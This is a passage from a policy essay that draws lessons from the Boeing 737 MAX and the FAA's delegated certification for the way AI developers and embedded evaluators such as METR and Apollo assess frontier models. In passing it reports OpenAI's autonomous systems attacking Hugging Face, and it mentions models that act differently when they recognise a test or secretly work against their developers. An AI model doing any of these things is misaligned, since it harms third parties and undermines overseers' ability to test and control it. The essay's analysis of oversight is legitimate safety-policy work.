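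Congress kept delegation, and unit members still work for the manufacturer. This implies that lawmakers thought the US system was badly designed but repairable. They may have kept delegation because they doubted that the FAA could do the work itself, so their choice isn't evidence that delegation is sound. But if they were right that the system could be repaired, the problems should ease as the reforms take effect.

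The reforms took effect slowly. The FAA missed the Act's September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers, and it did not set rules for reporting interference with unit members until September 2022. The Act gave it 30 days to start work on a rule requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems, which the Special Committee had recommended in January 2020. The agency published the final rule in April 2024, and existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to comply, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). In May 2024 Congress added annual ethics training for unit members. Problems in the first two or three years after the Act are therefore evidence about the old system as much as the new one.

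### The 2024 expert panel

The Act also required the FAA to convene experts to review ODAs for transport aeroplanes. The panel, drawn from industry, government, labour and academia, reported on 26 February 2024. The Air Current wrote that it had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted interviews and seven surveys. The panel's remit covered every company with such an ODA, but it focused on Boeing, according to a copy of its executive summary in *Boeing at X-Roads?*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. Its work therefore does little to show whether Boeing was unusual.

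By then Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members. The panel thought the new arrangement was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. It concluded that this affected how well unit members could do their work for the FAA, according to the summary in pslhub's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The panel also found that Boeing gave human factors too little weight and pilots too little say in aircraft design. This is worrying five years after the second crash, because mistaken assumptions about pilots had been central to the approval of MCAS.

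The summary identifies an opportunity for retaliation but does not report how often, if ever, unit members suffered it. But pay is the hardest part of the conflict of interest to fix. Boeing could stop project managers from influencing the salaries of unit members on their projects, but a company that employs its own examiners will always have some way to reward or punish them. This finding supports the objection to delegation in principle more than most of the evidence since 2020 does.

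The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* (2024). It addressed 44 of the recommendations to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 in September 2024.

The panel was studying Boeing, and much of its advice concerned the company's safety culture and safety management system, which only Boeing could change. The split therefore doesn't show that Boeing was responsible for five-sixths of the problem. One change to how the FAA supervises unit members could also matter more than a dozen changes to Boeing's internal procedures.

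### Undue pressure after the Act

The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The FAA had closed only 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and had been reviewing the other 20 for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing often left out details the FAA needed to judge whether the company had investigated properly, and the FAA did not enforce its requirement to provide them. In September 2023 the FAA added another layer of review, which lengthened its timetable from 30 days to 75.

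The number of allegations may mean that pressure was common, or that employees and the company had become more willing to report it. Boeing took almost six months on average to notify the FAA of an allegation before it revised its procedures in June 2023, and did so within seven days afterward. The FAA's delays are harder to excuse, because a unit member who waits more than a year for an answer may well decide that complaining isn't worth the risk.

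These complaints are evidence against blaming only the people who ran Boeing when it developed the MAX. Boeing replaced its chief executive after the crashes, yet the FAA office that oversees the company was investigating undue pressure again in 2021, and in 2024 the expert panel still found that retaliation was possible. Execution may still be part of the explanation, since new managers can inherit a bad culture, but Boeing was not solely responsible for the FAA's slow handling of complaints.

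### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Everyone on board survived. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Workers at its factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets, and a photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed, with retention bolts missing from three visible places.

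The approved design included the bolts, so their absence was a failure of manufacturing, not design approval.

The missing bolts are not good evidence against delegation either. The FAA stopped Boeing's unit members from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, so an FAA employee must have issued this aircraft's. By then the cabin interior probably hid the place where the bolts should have been. A final check by a government inspector does little good if the mistake happens earlier and nobody tells the inspector.

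The FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft, limited MAX production to 38 a month, and sent about 35 people to audit Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. In six weeks, the auditors made 97 allegations of non-compliance against Boeing and 21 against Spirit, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). They also recorded 23 cases of employees not following procedures or lacking proficiency. The FAA gave Boeing about 48 hours' notice, compared with the usual one or two weeks. The number of problems found suggests that routine inspections had been missing many of them.

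The subcommittee's staff also obtained Boeing's May 2024 survey of about 2,100 manufacturing employees. Only 47 per cent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. Some of the others may have had no firm view, and most were probably not unit members. But they were working under the FAA's limit of 38 aircraft a month, while Boeing had built as many as 52 a month in 2018. If employees felt rushed at the slower rate, they had probably felt at least as rushed before the crashes.

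Boeing also let workers at some of its factories inspect their own work. The FAA told the subcommittee that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest. In 2021, the inspector general had found much the same problem among Boeing engineers who approved their own designs.

### Why auditors called the FAA's oversight "not effective"

In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General published its audit of the FAA's oversight of Boeing production. The auditors had begun work in July 2022, well before the door plug accident, and examined the 737 and 787 production lines. They concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems were not effective.

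FAA inspectors carried out more than 300 audits in three years, when the agency's policy required 54. But they largely chose what to inspect based on their own experience and what was happening in the factory at the time. They seldom worked outside the weekday first shift, although Boeing does some assembly tasks only on other shifts. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so managers could not tell which of more than 6,800 final assembly processes nobody had checked.

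Inspectors also tended to treat related problems as separate. Over the three years they found 107 cases of non-compliance in inspection and testing at the 737 factory, and classified only three as systemic. One case they called isolated involved faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. When inspectors called a problem isolated, the FAA could let Boeing correct it without looking for the cause.

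The clearest example is the 787's fuselage. Manufacturers are supposed to inspect a part from the first production run to check that the process can produce what the design requires. Boeing could show a complete inspection for only one of the seven fuselage sections, which was also the only section with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not attempt the inspection until its 534th section. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevented errors, but neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed that most of the inspections were missing or had failed.

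Safety management systems had not solved the problem. In its 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing had promised to create one, but problems recorded in its manufacturing quality system did not feed into the safety system. The FAA had audited the safety system only once, six months after Boeing began using it, and had found nothing unsatisfactory. The 2024 rule makes such systems compulsory, but Boeing's experience shows that a company can have one and still leave important information out of it.

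In August 2023 FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing's unit members issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality. The auditors analysed the official's own inspection data and found that the average number of issues per 737 had been *rising* by 0.091 a month since December 2020. Over the 31 months to July 2023, that comes to

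0.091 × 31 ≈ 2.8

more issues per aircraft. Inspectors might have become more thorough, so the aircraft were not necessarily getting worse, but the data did not support a claim of steady improvement. The managers behind the request did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, and the FAA could not show the auditors any criteria for returning the authority. In the same month, the fuselage that would later lose its door plug left the supplier's factory for Renton. The FAA's senior leaders had not approved the request when the accident happened.

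The auditors made 16 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. Their findings closely resemble those of 2015, when the inspector general found that the FAA could not direct its inspections to the riskiest work. The same agency and ODA programme also handle design approval, so weak follow-up and poor communication probably affect more than factories. But the audit covered production, so it cannot show whether FAA engineers now question assumptions about pilots better, or whether manufacturers now report important design changes.

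### Evidence from other manufacturers

The Senate Commerce Committee's staff wrote that undue pressure "exists across different manufacturers and products". They based their report on seven named whistleblowers, three of whom had worked for Boeing, three for the FAA and one for General Electric (GE). The GE engineer, Richard Kucera, had worked on the GE9X, an engine for Boeing's 777X. He said he had to prepare engines for conformity tests and then conduct them on the FAA's behalf.

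This is a serious conflict of interest, and it arose at GE, which Boeing's managers did not run. But one engineer's account cannot show how common the problem was there, let alone across the industry. The 2015 audit offers some support for a wider problem, since it found concerns about undue pressure at unnamed companies.

In *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, the FAA engineer Mike Dostert, another of the whistleblowers, reported that the manager of GE's ODA told him FAA officials had instructed the company not to let its unit members call the agency, because the local office had no resources to answer their questions. This account is second-hand, but if it is true, the FAA created the same barrier between itself and unit members at GE that reviewers criticised at Boeing.

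Dostert called the idea of letting a profit-making company regulate itself fundamentally flawed, but objected to delegating to an *organisation* rather than to all delegation. Dostert wanted to return to the older system, in which Boeing proposed individual engineers from its own staff, and FAA staff assessed them, decided how much authority each should have and dealt with them directly. The 2020 Act met part of this objection by restoring the FAA's approval of individuals.

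Dostert's paper also gives some evidence that delegation can work well. The FAA used individual designees when it certified the Boeing 757, 767 and 777, and Dostert wrote that the agency's Seattle office had fewer staff then than after the MAX crashes. The success of those aircraft is a reason to doubt that having designees on the manufacturer's payroll was the decisive difference between them and the MAX. It does not prove that the designees made good decisions, though, and later designs may be harder to assess.

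Good work by unit members is generally harder to document than failure, because an engineer who rejects a bad design rarely attracts an investigation. But Boeing did find and report many of its own mistakes. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance at the company in three years, and Boeing had disclosed about 63 per cent of them itself. It had an incentive to do so, because the FAA waives penalties for many problems that companies disclose promptly. Boeing's share would also have been smaller if FAA inspectors had been finding more.

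Other manufacturers also supervised their suppliers weakly. In 2008, the year before Boeing got its ODA, the inspector general found that three of five manufacturers had no procedures for routinely visiting all their critical suppliers.

The evidence from other companies somewhat favours a failure in the design of the delegation system over one confined to Boeing. It falls far short of showing that delegation fails wherever regulators use it. The expert panel could have helped settle this by comparing Boeing with other ODA holders.

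### Boeing regains its powers

Boeing kept its ODA throughout this period. In May 2022 the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the usual five, because it wanted to check that Boeing was improving the independence of its unit members and dealing with interference. In an April 2025 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) asked the FAA whether Boeing had met those conditions. The following month the FAA renewed the ODA for another three years, from 1 June 2025.

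The FAA (2025) then let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA had promised the inspector general that by 30 September it would set measurable criteria for returning this authority. In its announcement, it cited a "thorough review" of production quality but did not say what standard Boeing had met.

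Boeing's unit members and government inspectors checked the same types of aircraft in alternating weeks for eight months, which allowed an unusually fair comparison. The FAA (2026) reported that the two groups made comparable findings, and it returned full authority for both aircraft to Boeing from 20 July 2026. This is some of the most direct evidence available that a manufacturer's employees can inspect as well as government staff.

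The comparison has limits. The FAA's announcement gave no figures, and the members of Boeing's unit knew that the agency was watching. Two groups of inspectors will also agree if both miss the same fault, as the door plug accident shows they might. And the results concern final inspections of finished aircraft, which require different judgement from approving a new design.

The decision reported in Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Associated Press, 2026) covered only certificates for individual aircraft, though the headline could suggest that Boeing had also regained the power to approve its own designs. The FAA argued that the change would free inspectors to look for problems earlier in production, where the door plug fault occurred. That is a good use of their time if there are enough of them. *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog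 Warns* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Mitch Behm, the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general, said shortages made it difficult for the FAA to complete all its required inspections. By that summer the FAA had raised the limit on MAX production to 47 a month.

In November 2026 the inspector general announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. The auditors will also examine the FAA's recently revised method of assessing risk, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, an article on the German trade site airliners.de. Because the audit covers several companies, it may help show whether Boeing's production problems are unusual.

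The 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, is a better test of design approval. Boeing and the FAA held their final certification meeting in October 2026 (Ostrower, *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*). In December, Canada's regulator expected to approve the aircraft within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). Its safety record will take years to build up, so a more useful early sign would be how often FAA engineers questioned Boeing's assumptions during certification, and what Boeing changed as a result.

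## What would each diagnosis require of AI developers who assess their own models?

If delegation is wrong in principle, AI developers should have outsiders assess their models. If the US system was badly designed, developers could keep assessing their own models, but only under a skilled regulator, with protection for the staff who do the testing and a new review of late changes. If Boeing and the FAA misused a sound system, the remedy is heavier penalties and a better company culture. In late 2026, AI developers still do most of the assessment themselves. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires them to get approval for a leading model before release, so they have more freedom than Boeing had.

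### Who assesses frontier models now

In AI self-assessment, a developer writes a policy that names the dangers it will test for, such as help with cyberattacks, and the level of ability at which it will add safeguards. Its staff run the tests, and its executives decide whether to release the model. Outsiders often test frontier models (the most capable ones) too, but OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as a supplement to the evaluations OpenAI runs under its own policy.

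The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice lets developers show that they comply. Those who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

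California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

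Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits cover developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), so an auditor could find that a company follows its own procedures without establishing that its models are safe.

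In September 2026, California passed further laws that created a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

The main federal instrument is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

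### Does any of this delegate public authority?

None of these rules clearly delegates public authority as the FAA does. When a member of Boeing's delegated unit approves a document, the approval counts as the FAA's, and the FAA can withdraw that authority. A safety tester at an AI company acts only for the company. The developer shows that its model is safe, but nobody has to make what certification calls a "finding" that it is.

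Elsewhere in the AI Act, the EU comes nearer to delegation by letting private bodies certify some high-risk AI systems, but general-purpose models do not go through that procedure. California's verification organisations are harder to classify. They would be exercising something close to public authority if a favourable verdict protected a developer from legal liability, but the verdict would be a form of disclosure if it only informed customers and the public.

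Copying even the flawed FAA system would tighten control over AI in one respect, because someone with a legal duty to the state would have to approve a model before release. Most AI developers do not yet face that check, so a finding that delegation failed in the 737 MAX case would not by itself mean that they are better off without it.

### What METR can do at Anthropic

The closest outside scrutiny comes from evaluators who work inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began with more limited access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models.

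Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have more control over what METR could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But much like an FAA engineer reading Boeing's account of MCAS, they could judge whether the reasoning was coherent but not whether the report left something out.

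On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement, which gives a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides whether a passage falls into one. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

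METR has already used these terms to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but called it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Boeing's engineers faced a comparable decision when they graded an MCAS failure as hazardous instead of catastrophic. No outsider published a second opinion on that grade before the MAX entered service.

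METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to take METR's judgement of it on trust.

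### OpenAI's narrower pilots

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a model in use is unsafe.

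Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

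| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo writes two public reports | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories and decides what they cover | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
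| What the assessor can say about its limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether conclusions depended on it | How redactions, or OpenAI's refusal to confirm what employees said, affected its conclusions | What access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep the most important findings from the public, because a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before its release. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a serious problem should at least reach people senior to the team that built the model.

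Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked more like contract work than assessment. He welcomed the voluntary programme as a whole but said it did not meet Altman's pledge.

Other critics objected to the limits on talking with employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee it has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, and that employees "tell you what you're missing." Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, accused the company of quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise".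 He may have had a grievance, since OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety staff, but he had also been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under such a rule, an assessor who heard from a Boeing engineer in 2015 that MCAS relied on a single sensor could not have reported it on the engineer's word alone. But the assessor could have looked for the design document, or told the public that Boeing had refused to confirm something relevant to safety. The FAA could do neither, because nobody told it about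 the engineer's doubts.

### If delegation was wrong in principle

On this diagnosis, a developer's employees may run tests and supply evidence, but someone else must judge whether a model is safe enough, and that judgement must bind the developer. With embedded assessors, someone else makes the judgement, but it does not bind the developer, who still decides whether to release the model.

The developer could also influence outsiders by choosing them, paying them or controlling what they see. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. But OpenAI had to approve each Transluce employee who would work there, and it decides whether to grant any request for more access. Some screening is sensible when visitors will see trade secrets, but a company could also use it to keep out its toughest critics. A government body could do the screening instead.

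In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges pointed out that the rules for accountants would generally treat it as a conflict of interest for an auditor to have lived with or dated the people under audit.

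One reply is that few people understand frontier models well, and many of them know one another. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave assessors who could not recognise a serious problem, just as the FAA's defenders feared that government engineers would lag behind industry. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is also some evidence that these ties do not prevent criticism. Neither reply addresses the point about authority. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the company still chooses whether to offer them, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

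A strict version of this remedy would therefore need a public body, or private assessors whom the state licenses and pays, perhaps through a levy on developers. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It has an interest in the details because it would be subject to the resulting arrangement.

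Moving the judgement outside the company would not be enough if outsiders saw only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can cause serious harm while the developer is still using it internally. The danger may depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Apollo, the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the finished version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo hopes to do this embedded work itself, so it benefits if developers accept the argument. Still, the first two reasons do not depend on trusting Apollo, and they match what happened with MCAS, which Boeing had finished designing by the time the FAA received its safety analysis.

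### If the system was badly designed

On this diagnosis, developers' own staff can continue to assess models, because they know the models best, but the law would have to change the conditions they work under. The first requirement is a regulator that can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Its own staff would handle the questions where a wrong answer is most dangerous, such as whether a model can evade human control, and leave more routine ones to the developer.

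The FAA had rules of this kind, and they failed partly because Boeing described MCAS as a modification of an older system. An AI developer could similarly describe a new ability as a small improvement to an existing product. A better rule would therefore depend on what the model can do and what it can access, not on whether the developer considers the ability new.

The second requirement is to protect the people who do the assessing. The law could make certain employees responsible for safety findings, give them a duty to the regulator and stop product managers from setting their pay. It could also bar anyone who trained a model from approving its assessment, since the inspector general found Boeing engineers approving their own designs. SB 53 already protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous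 internal channel. These provisions help an employee who is ready to make a formal complaint more than one who only has a doubt and would like to discuss it with an expert at the regulator.

OpenAI's pilot programmes share a weakness that the international panel criticised at Boeing, where unit members had trouble speaking freely to FAA engineers. If the company must approve a conversation first, an employee with an awkward concern may decide not to start one. The obvious fix is a legal right for safety staff to talk to assessors in confidence, with penalties for assessors who leak trade secrets.

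The third requirement is a new review when something important changes late in development. Yearly audits, as in Illinois, are too slow for this, because a developer could change a model the day after the auditors leave and nearly a year could pass before anyone outside reviewed it again.

These measures would amount to an AI version of ODA with better safeguards. They would also be expensive. The FAA had too few engineers overseeing Boeing, and a new AI regulator would compete for staff with companies that can pay far more.

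### If people misused a sound system

Those who blame Boeing's conduct would leave self-assessment in place and punish abuse of it. The September accord is close to this approach, since internal controls and board oversight are ways for a company to govern itself. SB 53 also takes part of this approach by forbidding false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

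A penalty deters only if it is large compared with what the developer gains by breaking the rule. A fine of $1 million would hardly have mattered to Boeing, which had at least $200 million at stake in its Southwest contract alone. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is much larger, at €1.5 billion for a developer with turnover of €50 billion.

The chance of getting caught matters too. Boeing's criminal penalty of $243.6 million only matched what prosecutors thought it had saved. If a company expects to save an amount *S* by deceiving a regulator, and the chance of punishment is *p*, a fine *F* outweighs the saving only when

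*p* × *F* > *S*, or *F* > *S* ÷ *p*.

If Boeing had an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed 2 × $243.6 million, or about $487 million. Boeing also had to pay compensation, and it lost far more from the grounding of the MAX, so the fine was not its only reason to be honest. But it suffered those losses because two aircraft crashed, and a deception that never led to an accident might have cost it nothing.

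Penalties also require proof. A jury acquitted the Boeing pilot accused of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and SB 53 exempts a developer's reasonable, good-faith statements. That exemption is fair, since nobody should pay a fine for an honest forecast that turns out wrong, but it means penalties mostly apply to lies. Boeing made several of its most serious mistakes about MCAS without telling a lie that prosecutors could identify.

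Dealing with honest mistakes requires a good safety culture, one that encourages engineers to question assumptions and obliges managers to respond. But regulators cannot easily order a company to have such a culture, or check whether it does. Even the safety management system that Boeing had promised the FAA missed problems recorded in its factories.

### A hypothetical late change

In a hypothetical case, a developer assesses a new model in March. Its testers ask the model to break into a simulated company network, and it succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards only if the success rate is above 10 per cent, so the safety team clears the model for release.

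In April product engineers connect the model to a web browser and a tool for running commands on other computers. They also let it try a task up to 50 times and keep whatever works. Nobody has retrained the model, so the product manager sees no reason to repeat the assessment. If each attempt still has a 2 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

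Six attempts would be enough to pass the 10 per cent threshold. The real chance of success over six attempts might be lower, because a model that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, or higher, because the new tools could make each attempt more likely to succeed. Either way, the March assessment no longer describes the product, much as Boeing's analysis no longer described MCAS once the system gained authority at low speed.

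The gap is realistic. In a related point reported by EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators who test only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Under the laws now in force, the result would depend on where the developer operates and how it reads the rules. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer could argue that it had not modified the model at all. Illinois's auditors might notice the change at their next yearly visit. The EU's code fits the case better because it calls for updated reports when a material change, which can include access to new tools, undermines the original reasoning. But the developer judges first whether that has happened, as Boeing did with MCAS.

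If the law required outsiders to make the judgement, the result would depend on when they made it. An independent body that approved the model in March and then moved on would not know about the tools. Its independence would not help, just as independence did not help the FAA's own training evaluators when they relied on an old description of MCAS. Outsiders still working inside the company in April might well hear about the tools and ask for the test to be repeated. But if the developer used the new version only internally, assessors working on Transluce's terms could not publish what they found.

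A well-designed system would have a specific rule for this. For example, new tools, more attempts or wider internet access might automatically cancel the part of an assessment that they affect, even if the product manager thought the change was minor. The developer would have to notify the regulator and rerun the network test with the tools connected, and somebody who had not built the tools would judge the result. This rule would very probably catch the problem.

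The rule would also be a burden, because AI companies change their products constantly and a regulator that received a notice for every change would soon stop reading them. The rule could limit full reviews to changes that give a model new ways to act on the outside world, and require only a quick automated retest for the rest. Somebody would then have to decide which changes need a full review, and developers would have a reason to design their changes to avoid one.

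If penalties and a good culture were the only safeguards, the outcome would depend on whether anyone at the company noticed that the March assessment did not cover 50 attempts with tools. The product manager has not lied or hidden anything, so there is nothing to punish. If an engineer pointed out the gap, somebody in a healthy company would repeat the test. If the manager ignored the engineer and told the public that the model had passed, penalties would become relevant, but probably only after an investigation uncovered the warning.

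### Bank examiners, accountants and unit members

The people designing these arrangements have mostly looked to banking and accounting for a model, and less to aviation. Anthropic compares METR's staff with the examiners who work inside large banks. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws more broadly on auditing in other high-stakes industries.

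Each comparison has a weak point. Bank examiners work for the state, as Gyges objected. Companies usually pay the accounting firms that audit them, which gives the firms a reason to be lenient, though the law sets standards for audits and punishes serious failures.

Delegated certification is a useful correction to both, because unit members at Boeing already had the access that embedded evaluators are now asking for. They worked in the same offices as the designers, understood the technology and could see internal documents. Some of them knew about the catastrophic simulator test, but this did not reach the FAA. Assessors therefore need a duty to pass on what they learn and a safe way to do so, as well as access.

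METR and Apollo are better off than Boeing's unit members because they can publish and their salaries do not come from the company they are assessing, but they have no comparable legal right to see anything. The comparison is unfair to unit members, whose job was to check compliance with regulations, not to investigate the company. That is a reason to define an AI assessor's duties more broadly, so that a danger that breaks no rule still has to be reported.

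### Judging without a standard or a long record

Aviation's unit members had regulations to apply, but AI assessors have hardly any. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra considers outside evaluation valuable but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because its training taught it to pass. Cotra would rather make the evidence public, so that other researchers can work out better standards, than rely on the private judgement of a few experts.

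Apollo Research proposes that developers state specific claims and assessors try to disprove them, which gives assessors something definite to test before any general standard exists. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. But a correct claim can still leave out the danger. Boeing's analysis of MCAS at high speed might have passed such a check even though it did not cover low speed.

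The lack of a standard weakens the case for relying on penalties, because a regulator can punish a developer for lying about a test but not for failing to meet a requirement that nobody has written. It strengthens the objection to having employees make the judgement, because an engineer can always defend a generous guess about an uncertain danger but risks exposure for misreading a clear rule in the employer's favour. Outsiders would also be guessing, though, and Anthropic's redactions show how hard it can be for anyone else to check their guesses. A rule on late changes is least affected, because people can insist that an assessment cover the product in use without agreeing on how safe is safe enough.

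AI also lacks aviation's long accident record. The safety statistics that the Special Committee cited had faults, but no AI developer can offer anything like them. Suppose a company had released 30 models without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk *r*, the highest risk still reasonably consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, would satisfy

(1 − *r*)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 9.5 per cent.

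A clean record of that length would therefore be consistent with a risk of nearly one in ten per release. Even this figure is optimistic, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so earlier releases are weaker evidence about the next one.

The record is too short to show that self-assessment works, even though nothing terrible has happened yet. Outside assessment is even newer, so the record doesn't directly support it either. Governments could gather better evidence by having a developer's staff and an outside team assess the same models separately and comparing their findings, much as Boeing and the FAA inspected the same types of aircraft in alternate weeks. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold offers one such comparison. A few dozen comparisons would begin to show whether developers' assessors are consistently more lenient, although both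 teams could still miss the same danger.
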